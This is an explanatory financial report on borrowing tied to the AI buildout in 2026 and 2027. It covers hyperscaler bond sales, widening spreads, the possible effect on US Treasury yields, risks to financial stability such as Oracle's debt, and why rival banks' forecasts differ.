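Hyperscalers make up a larger share of net bond issuance than of gross issuance because most other companies sell bonds largely to replace old ones. Goldman expects hyperscalers to sell $308 billion of bonds in 2027, which would be 13% of the $2.4 trillion it forecasts in gross US investment-grade issuance. Subtracting their roughly $22 billion of maturing debt leaves about $286 billion, or 25% of the $1.15 trillion it forecasts in net issuance.

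AI's share of bond issuance depends on which market is counted. Nasdaq Private Market's *Debt Doesn’t Hallucinate* puts it at about 15% of US investment-grade issuance and 20% of high-yield issuance in 2026. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) reported that companies, banks and governments worldwide had sold $6.61 trillion of bonds by late October, including $368 billion from hyperscalers and data-centre developers. That $368 billion was about 6% of the total, but about a third of the increase from the year before.

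| Market | AI's share | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| New US investment-grade bonds, 2026 | 15% to 18% | Nasdaq Private Market, Ablon |
| New US high-yield bonds, 2026 | 18% to 20% | Ablon, Nasdaq Private Market |
| New US investment-grade bonds of 15 years or more, 2026 | 40% | Ablon |
| All new corporate bonds | 25% | Della Fave |
| Net new investment-grade bonds in dollars | about 30% | Eufinger and Sakasai |
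| All new bonds worldwide, including governments' | 6% | 金融界 |

### Signs of strain in 2026

In a June recording from Goldman Sachs (2026), Max Lukianchikov, who works in Goldman's markets division, called demand for AI debt "staggering". Spreads were still very low, which he attributed to investors caring more about a bond's total yield. He warned that supply could begin to exceed demand.

Insurers were already ordering fewer long-term AI bonds. In the first quarter, about 15 of Ablon's insurance clients would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI debt sale. By the end of the second quarter, only about half as many did. Insurers are among the main buyers of very long bonds, so technology companies can't easily replace them.

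By July the strain was visible in bond prices. AI companies had sold $75 billion of bonds in a month, and the spread on Goldman's basket of AI bonds widened by 22 basis points in a week. Spreads on ten-year bonds rose by 12 basis points for Alphabet and 16 for Meta, compared with two for the average investment-grade bond. By early August the basket's spread was nearly double its twelve-month low.

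Big AI bond sales then stopped for September and the first half of October, and the market calmed. But investors still demanded higher yields from AI companies than from other borrowers. Papai removed nine AI borrowers from the investment-grade index and found that the remaining companies' average spread was 2 to 2.5 basis points lower than the full index's, 鉅亨網 reported. A year earlier, it had been half a basis point higher.

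Those differences look small because the nine companies make up only about 6% of the index. To raise the average by that much, their own spread must be roughly 35 basis points above the index. The same calculation puts their spread about 12 basis points below the index a year earlier, so investors had gone from treating these companies as safer than average to charging them more than average.

The cost of insurance against default also rose. In October, five-year protection on Oracle's debt reached a record 261 basis points a year, or $2.61 million for every $100 million insured. Protection on Broadcom's debt reached a record 136 basis points.

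Meta's spread has probably risen too. Meta sold a 30-year bond in October 2025 at a spread of 98 basis points, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. A year later, AFP reported a yield of more than 7%. If that was for a ten-year bond, the spread was about 170 basis points.

Lotfi Karoui, who counted AI debt at Goldman in 2025 and now works for the bond manager PIMCO, says the companies' unpredictable spending and borrowing schedules have pushed their yields close to those of riskier borrowers.

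The hyperscalers had to pay more to sell new bonds when they returned in late October. Lynam's November note put that month's average new-issue concession at about 18 basis points for AI deals, compared with under seven for other companies. AI deals since early 2025 had averaged about eight. The November figure covers only a few days of sales, so one difficult deal could have raised it a lot.

Microsoft can easily afford such a concession, which adds $45 million a year to the interest on $25 billion of bonds. It matters more to existing bondholders. If yields on a company's old 30-year bonds rise by 18 basis points to match its new ones, the old bonds lose more than 2% of their value, or about four months' interest. Investors who expect another large sale soon therefore have a reason to delay buying.

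Lenders had also earned very little extra for taking the risk. From January to early November, US investment-grade bonds returned only 0.1 percentage points more than government bonds, and high-yield bonds returned no more than government bonds. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman expects spreads to widen modestly and AI debt to keep diverging from the rest of the market. It recommends holding less technology debt than the index does, according to 金融界.

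### Is the market full, or does it want a better price?

Papai thinks the bond market's limits already bind. In July he wrote that investors' capacity to buy more had shrunk considerably. He listed what would have to change before they could absorb the next round of spending:

- The companies slow down and say more clearly how much they will borrow.
- They sell bonds in more currencies and with a wider range of maturities.
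- Banks, private credit funds and other asset managers provide more of the money.
- Bond prices fall far enough to attract new buyers.

Papai warned that a heavy sell-off in AI bonds would hurt the companies' shares and could spread to other investment-grade debt.

Lynam also thinks the US investment-grade market is the constraint, but she is "not concerned about access to capital". She expects more debate about where the companies borrow and what they pay.

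Prices across the wider bond market support Lynam's view. In November 2025, Guy LeBas of the wealth manager Janney told Fortune that the average investment-grade spread was about 85 basis points and could reach 95 if the hyperscalers kept borrowing. After a year of record bond sales, the average spread was about 89. AI companies had to pay noticeably more to borrow, but most other borrowers did not.

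High yields have helped attract lenders. In October the investment-grade index yielded more than 6%, for the third time since the financial crisis, and investors put $5 billion into investment-grade funds in one week, compared with an average of $3 billion. Foreign investors bought about $304 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which is almost exactly the amount of dollar bonds that the hyperscalers may sell in 2027. However, those investors can also choose from many other companies' bonds.

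This demand could weaken if interest rates fell. Papai calculated in October that spreads made up less than 13% of the yield on investment-grade bonds, a record low, so most of investors' return came from the general level of interest rates. Morgan Stanley estimated that data centres would need $1.5 trillion of outside capital and expected no financing bottleneck. But it warned that a sharp economic slowdown and falling yields would reduce demand from insurers and pension funds.

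Lynam would like the companies to give lenders a timetable. A hyperscaler could sell bonds in one quarter and promise not to sell more for the next few, so buyers wouldn't have to worry about another sale the following month. Competition makes that promise hard to make. Meta told investors in a regulatory filing that it needed to secure capital before its competitors used up the available sources.

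Slower growth in capital spending would also help. Ablon can imagine the hyperscalers' bonds rallying if that happened, even as shares in their suppliers fell.

### Where else the money could come from

Lynam expects private funds to provide most of the financing that the bond market can't. In August she counted $4.5 trillion of unspent money that investors had committed to funds for private credit, infrastructure, real estate and private equity, and by November the total was $4.6 trillion. The project finance that Goldman expects in 2027 is a small part of that. The $300 billion it forecast until mid-November is under 7%, and the $545 billion in its note of 17 November, which 东方财富网 reported, is about 12%.

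Much of the money is meant for other uses, though. Private equity funds raise it mainly to buy companies, and property funds also need it for homes and warehouses. Infrastructure funds already finance many data centres, but Goldman Sachs estimated in June that they had just $400 billion uninvested.

Private lenders have so far lent much more slowly than Goldman's 2027 forecast would require. Between the start of 2025 and early November 2026, they completed $225 billion of data-centre deals, or about $10 billion a month, not counting loans against chips. Goldman's earlier forecast of $300 billion works out at $25 billion a month, and its raised forecast at $45 billion. Banks and public bond investors will provide some of the project finance, but private funds would still have to lend much faster. Goldman also acknowledged in its November note that defaults on private credit had just reached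 a record.

Private funds don't entirely avoid the concentration problem either. Insurers and pension funds provide much of the funds' capital, and Lynam's clients already count their AI exposure across the whole institution.

Bonds in other currencies bring in new lenders, because many investors prefer or have to hold debt in their own currency. The hyperscalers have already borrowed in Canadian and Australian dollars, Swiss francs, sterling and yen. Amazon sold C$14 billion of bonds in Canada, breaking Alphabet's record of C$8.5 billion. Alphabet also raised £5.5 billion in Britain, partly with a 100-year bond.

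Most of these markets are small. If the dollar's share of hyperscalers' borrowing falls from 80% to 70%, as Papai expects, they will borrow about $130 billion in other currencies in 2027, roughly $45 billion more than if the share stayed at 80%. The euro market is the obvious place for much of that. Goldman expects European investment-grade sales of €900 billion in 2027, and Lynam said in August that Europe had supplied surprisingly little AI debt. At the end of September, Meta was preparing to sell its first euro bonds.

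The companies could also sell shorter bonds, which Ablon said investors find easier to accept. A lender can judge Amazon's prospects over five years with more confidence than over thirty. But Papai expects AI's share of investment-grade bonds of up to seven years to rise as well, from about 10% in 2026 to between 20% and 25% in 2027. Regional banks, electricity companies and borrowers financing chips for OpenAI would then compete for money from the same insurers.

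The high-yield market can absorb less borrowing than the investment-grade market. Goldman expects all American companies to sell $375 billion of high-yield bonds in 2027, less than a sixth of its forecast for investment-grade bonds.

Asset-backed securities could free up money that lenders have already committed. Suppose private lenders put up $120 million to build Alder's data centre. Once the building is finished and Alder is paying rent, the project company can sell insurers or bond funds securities backed by the lease and repay the original lenders. Those lenders can then finance another building. This helps only after data centres open, so construction delays would also delay the repayments.

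### Who would feel a higher price?

Higher interest costs probably won't stop the hyperscalers from borrowing. If spreads rose by one percentage point, $440 billion of new bonds would cost them an extra $4.4 billion a year in interest, less than 0.4% of the capital spending Goldman expects in 2027.

Project companies are much less able to absorb higher interest rates. The one that owns Alder's building receives $17 million a year in rent and pays about $14 million to its lenders. If it had to borrow at 9% instead of 8%, its payments would rise to almost $15 million, and the rent left for its owners would fall by nearly 30%. The owners might ask Alder for more rent, put in more of their own money or cancel the project.

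S&P expects the same divide in 2027. It thinks credit will remain available, but weaker borrowers may pay more and lose access to the market sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

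## What could the borrowing do to interest rates and financial stability?

AI borrowing has probably pushed up the interest rate the US government pays, but by much less than the war with Iran and the inflation that came with it. The risk to financial stability could be larger, because repaying much of the debt depends on AI revenue the borrowers don't have yet.

### How company bonds can raise the government's interest rate

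"Crowding out" usually means that heavy government borrowing makes loans more expensive for businesses. In August 2026 Ma (2026), in *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*, described the same process running the other way, with companies making it more expensive for the government to borrow. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion to put into 30-year bonds:

1. In an ordinary year few companies sell bonds that long, so the fund buys $900 million of US government bonds (Treasuries) and $100 million of company bonds.
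2. Amazon then sells 30-year bonds that pay one percentage point more than Treasuries. The fund buys $300 million of them, which leaves $600 million for Treasuries.
3. The government still has just as much to borrow. It must offer a higher yield to attract someone else, such as an investor who would otherwise have bought shares or shorter bonds.
4. Yields on existing Treasuries rise to match, and lenders raise the rates they base on them, including mortgage rates. Amazon's next bond also costs more.

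Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert Financial, told AFP that an investor who might otherwise buy a Treasury "might decide to buy Microsoft." The Straits Times printed the story.

Some buyers also add to the pressure by hedging. They want Amazon's spread but not the risk of rising interest rates, so they buy the bond and sell a Treasury of the same maturity. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) explains that this hedging matters more for hyperscalers than for other companies because more of their bonds are long-term. Since the start of 2025, 41% of hyperscalers' bonds have had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for the US corporate bond index.

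Even floating-rate loans can have this effect, according to *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Private lenders tend to charge a floating rate, but the owner of a data centre usually wants a fixed one. The owner can sign a swap with a bank to pay a fixed rate and receive a floating one. The bank then carries the same interest-rate risk as the holder of a long-term bond, and may sell Treasuries to offset it. Market participants told the economists that such swaps may have carried as much of this risk as $50 billion of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

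### Why yields were so high in October 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield was above 5.3%, its highest since 2002, when AFP published its story on 6 October. It peaked at 5.36% and had fallen to 5.18% a week later, according to *Tech-Giganten sollen für KI mehr langfristige Schulden aufnehmen als US-Regierung* (2026), on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

The yield had risen by more than a percentage point since January, and about half of that rise came in September and early October. On 1 September, Michael Cembalest (2026) wrote in *Rear Window*, a note for clients of JPMorgan's asset-management business, that the yield had risen by roughly half a percentage point so far that year, to between 4.6% and 4.8%.

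AFP said the other cause of the rise was inflation, which it blamed on the war and high energy prices. Oil was back above $100 a barrel in the third quarter, according to Peytavin (2026) in *Monthly Market Review*. Inflation reduces what a bond's fixed payments will buy and leads investors to expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates high.

The government's finances also affect interest rates. TwentyFour Asset Management points to federal debt of more than $40 trillion and annual deficits well above 6% of GDP. Japanese investors, who used to buy long-dated Treasuries at almost any price, can now get attractive yields at home. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* also cited uncertainty about government policy, including how little Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh tells investors about his plans.

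Warsh partly blames AI for higher borrowing costs. "The competition for capital is real," he said in September (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group told AFP that, because of the AI debt, he wouldn't expect yields to fall dramatically even if the war and oil prices settled down. AFP gave no calculation to support that.

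### How large is AI borrowing next to the government's?

For the most widely quoted comparison, Cembalest counted about $320 billion of debt that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia sold in 2026, including debt of separate companies whose data-centre leases they guarantee. He then converted the long-dated part into **ten-year equivalents**, which measure how much interest-rate risk investors take on.

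A one-percentage-point rise in yields reduces the value of a 30-year bond by about 12% and a ten-year bond by about 7%. If Alder, the invented company from earlier, sold $100 million of 30-year bonds, its investors would lose about $12 million from such a rise, as much as they would lose on about $170 million of ten-year bonds. The sale therefore counts as about $170 million in ten-year equivalents. A $100 million sale of five-year bonds would count as only about $60 million.

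Wallstreetcn reported that Cembalest put AI borrowing at $303 billion in ten-year equivalents, or 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing. The copy of the note on JPMorgan's website gives $310 billion and 50%. The AI figures are almost the same, so the percentage must have changed mainly because the implied government borrowing rose from about $450 billion to $620 billion. The 50% is probably a correction. The note is dated 1 September, but its chart of this ratio uses data from 2 September, so Cembalest seems to have revised it after publication.

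Other economists estimate much lower percentages. De Vere and colleagues expected AI companies to sell about $300 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, worth up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, and put that at about an eighth of the Treasury's supply. Srini Ramaswamy, one of those colleagues, later raised the share to roughly 15%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Leilei Lu and Dora Xia of AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies, compared dollar amounts without converting them to ten-year equivalents and got one-fifth, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

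| Estimate | AI borrowing | Government borrowing it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vere and colleagues (February) | up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, forecast for 2026 | All Treasury issuance, in ten-year equivalents | about 12% |
| Ramaswamy (June) | AI-related issuance | All Treasury issuance, by duration | about 15% |
| Lu and Xia (November) | $160 billion of hyperscalers' dollar bonds, January to September | $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries | 20% |
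| Cembalest (September) | $310 billion in ten-year equivalents, January to August | New long-term Treasury borrowing | 50% |
| Cembalest, as 卜 reported it | $303 billion in ten-year equivalents | New long-term Treasury borrowing | 68% |

The Dallas economists and Cembalest have similar figures for AI borrowing, but the Dallas ratio implies government borrowing of about $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents, nearly five times Cembalest's figure for government borrowing. The Dallas economists count everything the Treasury sells, while Cembalest appears to count only the net increase in long-dated debt, after repayments. His measure is better for judging how much new money investors have to find, but it produces the largest percentage, which readers can easily mistake for a share of all government borrowing.

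### How much of the rise did AI debt cause?

These ratios don't measure the effect on yields, which depends on how readily other investors buy the bonds. With a ratio of 50%, an extra 0.05 percentage points of yield might be enough to draw investors from shares and short-term bonds, in which case the government's borrowing costs would barely rise. But investors could also require an extra half a point, which would be a large increase.

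In *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, the newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026) disputes the idea that AI companies take money from a fixed pool, because banks create new deposits when they lend, but it accepts that investors will take on only a limited amount of the risk in long-dated bonds. It also reproduces a Financial Times chart in which the Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market.

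Long-dated bonds from technology companies and the Treasury became harder to sell over the summer. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* found that the new-issue concession on long bonds (the extra yield a borrower offers over its existing bonds) rose from 5 basis points for Nvidia in June to more than 20 for Amazon in July and Alphabet in August. Demand at auctions of 30-year Treasuries also weakened slightly.

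The AMRO estimate by Lu and Xia is the best direct measurement of the effect on interest rates. They looked at 14 hyperscaler bond sales between January 2023 and October 2026, dropping two announcements that fell on the same day as major economic data. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on days when companies announced bond sales than on all other days.

They also split the yield into parts. A ten-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over the ten years, plus a **term premium**, the extra return they want for tying up their money. Crowding out should raise the term premium, and the premium rose about 2.5 basis points more on those days. Expected short-term rates did not change significantly.

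Adding up 3.8 basis points over 14 deals gives 53 basis points, about half of the rise in yields during 2026. That sum assumes none of the effect faded, but some of it probably did, because investors who sell Treasuries to hedge a new bond may buy them back later. Lu and Xia point out that the estimate could also be too low, because investors often know a big sale is coming and react before the announcement. With only 14 deals, a couple of unusual days could change the average a lot.

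Lotfi Karoui, a former Goldman strategist now at PIMCO, thinks investors have exaggerated AI's role in raising bond yields. The ten-year yield rose 51 basis points between the eve of the Iran war and 27 May. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, he attributes 38 of those to higher expected short-term rates and only 13 to the term premium. Even if AI debt caused the whole increase in the term premium, it would explain only about a quarter of the rise in the yield. Karoui also found that other companies were selling unusually few 30-year bonds, so some of the hyperscalers' long bonds made up for that shortfall.

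Jonathan Hill, an inflation strategist at Barclays, instead saw signs of an investment boom that spring. He told BNN Bloomberg that real yields, which exclude expected inflation, had risen while inflation expectations stayed fairly steady. But real yields also rise when investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates by more than inflation, so his evidence fits Karoui's explanation too.

The timing of the autumn rise in yields supports Karoui. The ten-year yield rose by more than half a percentage point between 1 September and 6 October, when big AI bond sales had stopped. If AI bonds were the main cause, yields should have climbed fastest during the summer rush of sales, though investors may have been preparing for the sales they expected in 2027. On 19 August the Treasury tried to ease the pressure by announcing that it would buy back at least $11 billion of long-dated bonds a month,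 up from $5 billion. Two weeks later the ten-year yield was slightly higher than before the announcement.

Yields have risen in other countries too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, found government yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. It attributed the rise in Britain mainly to expected central bank rates, which energy prices and resilient growth had pushed up. Bond markets are linked, so some of the increase may have spread from the United States, but a shared energy shock is a simpler explanation.

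Four European Central Bank economists found no sign that hyperscaler borrowing had raised government yields in the euro area, and little effect on other companies (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, *Big tech, big debt*, blog post, 31 August 2026). Demand for European companies' new bonds stayed strong, although some companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same day as a hyperscaler. The hyperscalers had only about €40 billion of euro-denominated bonds outstanding, slightly over 1% of the main indices.

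The economists described three ways this could change. A large supply of new bonds could force similar borrowers to pay more, investors could sell other bonds to make room, and index funds would have to buy more hyperscaler bonds as those bonds became a larger share of the index. Their only comment on the United States was that AI borrowing had "reportedly" contributed to higher real yields, so the post isn't independent evidence of an effect there.

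AI debt may have added roughly 10 to 35 basis points to the ten-year yield, out of a rise of more than 100. The lower end is most of the term premium that Karoui found by May, and the upper end is the sum of Lu and Xia's term-premium effect over all 14 deals. This range is a guess, and the true effect could fall outside it. An increase of 25 basis points would cost the government $2 billion a year on the $800 billion of long-term securities it sold from January to September. It would also add nearly $70 a month to the payments on a new $400,000 mortgage.

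The effect could grow in 2027, when Goldman expects hyperscalers to sell far more bonds. However, they may choose shorter maturities, which would put less pressure on long-term yields. According to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), the effect could also weaken as spreads on AI bonds widen, because the bonds look less like Treasuries and fewer investors treat the two as substitutes.

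AI spending can also raise interest rates without any borrowing. If Alphabet pays for a data centre in cash, it can't use that cash to buy Treasuries or return it to shareholders, who might have lent it. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be raising real interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital. Goldman's forecast of $1.2 trillion in spending matters more for this effect than any forecast of borrowing.

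### What if AI disappoints?

In late September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that "the risk of a sharper correction persists". AFP reported that the committee was particularly worried that investors could cut their earnings expectations if AI development, or its adoption by companies, was slower than they had hoped. The bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the BBC on 1 October that everybody is "currently priced to be a winner", although past booms had plenty of losers (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

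The Bank for International Settlements expects a big fall in AI shares to cut consumer spending more sharply than past falls did, because American households now hold more shares relative to their income. That ratio has more than doubled since 2010, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The rating agency Fitch called the exposure of the economy and capital markets to such a fall "significant", according to Carrier Management (2026).

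Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries. In an August letter, he warned that investors were using more borrowed money in bond and share markets, which could make a fall in prices worse (Financial Stability Board, 2026). When prices fall, these investors often have to sell to repay their lenders, which pushes prices down further. Hedge funds held 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025, though AFP reported that their share has since fallen.

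By November the Bank of England's main concern was how AI companies finance one another. It called the arrangements increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and thought they made trouble more likely to spread. For instance, an AI laboratory might raise money from a hyperscaler and spend it on that hyperscaler's computing power. Cembalest found that an unusually high share of profits at large American companies came from increases in the value of their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. If the laboratories ran short of money, their investors could lose a customer and have to write down an investment at the same time.

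Bad news about AI has done modest damage so far. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell nearly 7% in July amid doubts about the AI boom, but the Bank of England judged in November that spillovers between markets had been limited.

### Oracle as a test case

Oracle is the weakest of the five hyperscalers. Its free cash flow is negative, and S&P rates it one step above high yield. AFP put its debt at $125 billion. It also reported that Oracle's cash was shrinking every quarter and that a huge data-centre project in New Mexico might be late.

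A lot depends on OpenAI, which in September 2025 promised Oracle $60 billion a year for computing power. Cembalest noted at the time that OpenAI didn't yet earn that much, and that Oracle hadn't built the data centres, which would need as much electricity as four nuclear plants produce. Oracle has to borrow and build before most of the money arrives, and it owes interest in the meantime, so a delay would cost it money even if OpenAI eventually pays in full.

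Malek worries about what would happen if Oracle couldn't pay for something. Trouble with its debt, he told AFP, "could trigger contagion" across AI finance. AFP's story doesn't explain how, but there are several plausible routes:

- **Landlords.** If Oracle missed its rent, the project companies it leases from might be unable to pay their own lenders.
- **A downgrade.** If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, many insurers and pension funds would have to sell its bonds or stop buying them. Its $125 billion of debt equals a third of all the high-yield bonds that Goldman expects American companies to sell in 2027, so the high-yield market would struggle to absorb it quickly.
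- **Other borrowers.** Investors might decide that they had misjudged AI debt in general, and demand higher yields from smaller cloud companies that need to borrow again soon.

Investors have become more worried about an Oracle default, judging by the price of insurance against one. Five-year protection cost about 30 basis points a year in mid-2025, 150 in June 2026 and a record 261 in October. Under the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the record price implies about a one-in-five chance of default within five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of protection also charge extra for taking the risk.

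That repricing has mildly tested Malek's argument, and contagion has been limited. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose almost ninefold, but the average spread on investment-grade bonds hardly changed. Investors demanded higher returns on other AI companies' debt, but they seem to have treated Oracle as a special case. They had good reason to, since Cembalest put Meta's debt at only 0.45 times its EBITDA, even after including debt that Meta guarantees for others. A missed payment would be a much harsher test, because investors would have to find out quickly who else was owed money.

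### Why slower spending could help hyperscaler bonds

Zach Ablon of Goldman's credit sales desk doesn't think a slowdown in AI spending would necessarily hurt lenders. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in August, he described a scenario in which the hyperscalers' shares rise and their spreads narrow significantly, while shares in companies that supply the AI buildout fall.

If Alder cancelled its next data centre, it would no longer have to sell new bonds. Investors would then stop worrying about another large sale, so the price of its existing bonds would rise. Alder would put its customers' payments towards interest and savings instead of construction. The company that expected to sell Alder $250 million of chips would lose the order.

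Ablon said that clients have been using the credit market to hedge their AI shares, for example with bets that make money if hyperscaler spreads widen. If spending slowed, an investor who held both chip shares and such a bet could lose on both, because the shares could fall while spreads narrowed.

His scenario works best if companies choose to cut spending and their existing business stays healthy. If they cut because customers had stopped paying for AI, their income would fall too, although Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could still rely on the large businesses they had before the boom. Oracle has less to rely on. Borrowing less would help it, but it would still owe its $125 billion, and it is counting on OpenAI to keep buying computing power.

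## How does the forecast compare with rival forecasts and with borrowing so far?

Goldman expects the five hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026. Three other big banks expect the same companies' borrowing in the US market to fall. According to 中财网's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026), Citi predicts a drop of more than 10% in their dollar bond sales, and Barclays predicts a drop of 12.3% in their overall supply. Bank of America predicts a drop of almost 20%, but its count also includes loans and commercial paper (short-term debt repaid within months).

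No other analyst seems to have commented on the $1.2 trillion that AFP reported as Goldman's borrowing forecast. The closest match comes from Morgan Stanley, which in June forecast more than $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026 and projected that issuance would "more than double next year", according to Baltimore Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Taken literally, that means more than $1.14 trillion in 2027. AFP could conceivably have credited a Morgan Stanley forecast to Goldman.

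The newspaper more likely misreported a forecast that borrowing would double from 2025 to 2026. Morgan Stanley had counted $236 billion of AI borrowing by 31 May 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, which implies about $59 billion in the first five months of 2025. After such a slow start to 2025, a total of $570 billion for 2026 could easily be more than double the previous year's. A forecast of $1.14 trillion for 2027 would also have made a much bigger headline than $570 billion for 2026.

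### What other firms have forecast

JPMorgan has forecast borrowing for 2026 but apparently not for 2027. According to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026), Erica Spear and her colleagues at the bank wrote in August that debt-funded AI investment would be important in the coming years, and that chip-backed financing could reach trillions of dollars by the end of the decade.

The rating agencies have concentrated on risk, and neither Moody's nor S&P appears to have published a forecast of the hyperscalers' borrowing in 2027. In September, Moody's put the companies' total financial commitments at $2.8 trillion.

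Jeff Eason, head of investment-grade credit research at the trading firm Citadel Securities, expects American technology companies to borrow more than $500 billion by 2028 to buy chips, about half of it in 2028 alone, according to 杨 in *美国AI债务融资史无前例！城堡证券：2028年将超5000亿美元*. That leaves roughly $250 billion for the years before 2028, less than the $320 billion of chip financing Goldman expects in 2027 alone.

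Goldman counts projects worldwide and Eason counts American companies, but this difference probably explains little of the gap because American companies do most of the borrowing. Timing explains more, since Eason made his forecast in August, when Goldman still expected only $300 billion of project finance in 2027 for buildings and chips together. He also warned that his figure might be too low.

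Goldman Sachs Asset Management's December figure of more than $600 billion for AI debt could be for 2026 or 2027. Free Press Journal reported it alongside a forecast of $1.8 trillion of AI investment worldwide, the amount Goldman's economists expect in 2027. The debt figure is about a third of that, close to the share of capital spending that Goldman's credit strategists expect hyperscalers to fund with debt. The asset managers may therefore have applied a similar share to the whole industry.

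If the asset managers did mean 2027, their figure is far below $985 billion, the sum of Goldman's separate forecasts for hyperscaler bonds and project finance. But their wording, "could exceed", sets no upper limit, and their figure may leave out private loans.

| Forecaster | When published or reported (2026) | Forecast for 2027 | Borrowers and debt covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | June | over $1.14 trillion, if the report is accurate | All AI-related debt worldwide |
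| Citadel Securities | August | none for 2027 alone; over $500 billion in total by 2028 | American technology companies' public and private debt for chips |
| Goldman, Lynam's team | Early November | $440 billion | Five hyperscalers' bonds in all currencies |
| Goldman, Lynam's team | 17 November | $545 billion | Project finance worldwide for buildings and chips |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management | 3 December | over $600 billion, possibly for 2026 | AI-related debt, not defined further |
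| Citi | 6 December | down more than 10% | Large technology companies' dollar bonds |
| Barclays | 6 December | down 12.3% | Large technology companies' overall supply |
| Bank of America | 6 December | down almost 20% | Large technology companies' debt, including loans and commercial paper |

### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

A little over half of the gap between Goldman's and Citi's forecasts arises because Goldman counts bonds in all currencies and Citi counts only dollar bonds. The hyperscalers will have sold roughly $300 billion of bonds in 2026. If 80% of that is in dollars, as the Goldman trader Jeffrey Papai assumes, their dollar bonds will total $240 billion, and the 10% fall that Citi forecasts would bring this to $216 billion in 2027. Papai expects the dollar share to fall to 70%, so $308 billion of Goldman's $440 billion would be in dollars.

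Goldman's forecast is $224 billion higher than Citi's. About $132 billion of the difference is bonds in euros, yen and other currencies, which Citi's forecast doesn't cover. The other $92 billion is in dollar bonds, where Goldman expects sales to rise by nearly 30% and Citi expects them to fall.

The gap between Barclays's forecast and Goldman's could be larger. If "overall supply" means bonds in every currency, a 12.3% fall from $300 billion gives about $263 billion, $177 billion less than Goldman expects. Converting Bank of America's forecast in the same way would require knowing how much the companies owe in loans and commercial paper. But the forecast includes both, so Bank of America can't be assuming that hyperscalers will just replace their bonds with bank loans.

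Hyperscalers may replace some of their ordinary bonds with convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. A company usually pays less interest on convertibles because the investor also gets a chance to profit from its shares. Amazon sold $13 billion of them in the first week of December, and 中财网 suggests that other companies may follow. Convertibles have their own market and buyers, so forecasts of ordinary bond sales probably leave them out. If hyperscalers sold $50 billion of convertibles in place of ordinary bonds, Citi's bond forecast could be right even though the companies borrowed just as much in total.

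The banks agree more about the market as a whole. Citi and the others still expect record sales of highly rated bonds in 2027, as does Goldman, which forecasts $2.4 trillion in the United States. 정 (2026), in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*, cites a Bloomberg report that put expected US investment-grade corporate issuance at a record $1.76 trillion in 2026. Goldman's figure for 2027 is $640 billion higher, and the hyperscalers' extra dollar bonds would supply only about $70 billion of that, so Goldman probably counts some bonds that Bloomberg leaves out.

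### Goldman's record in 2026

Goldman's forecast for 2026 was too low. In late July, its credit strategists expected the hyperscalers to sell $250 billion of bonds over the year, including the $194 billion sold in the first half, 中财网 reported. By early November, the companies had sold $296 billion.

| Period in 2026 | Bonds sold by the five hyperscalers | Total since January |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | $194 billion | $194 billion |
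| July to 28 October | about $35 billion | about $229 billion |
| 29 October to early November | $67 billion | $296 billion |

Until late October the forecast looked reasonable. Then the five companies sold five deals in about a week, according to 赵. Amanda Lynam wrote a note on 3 November that counted three deals worth $41.7 billion. Two more deals, worth another $25 billion, followed within two days. (The Chinese account of her note gives the old full-year forecast as "$25 billion", a slip for $250 billion.)

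The forecast missed by 18% for the full year, but Goldman made it in July, when the companies had already sold some of that year's bonds. Goldman expected them to sell $56 billion of bonds in the remaining months, and they sold at least $102 billion.

The five companies may have sold few ordinary bonds since. On 28 November EconoTimes reported that estimates of their borrowing ranged from $228 billion to $296 billion. These are almost exactly the totals before and after the rush, so the estimates probably differ because they were made at different times rather than because they included different kinds of debt.

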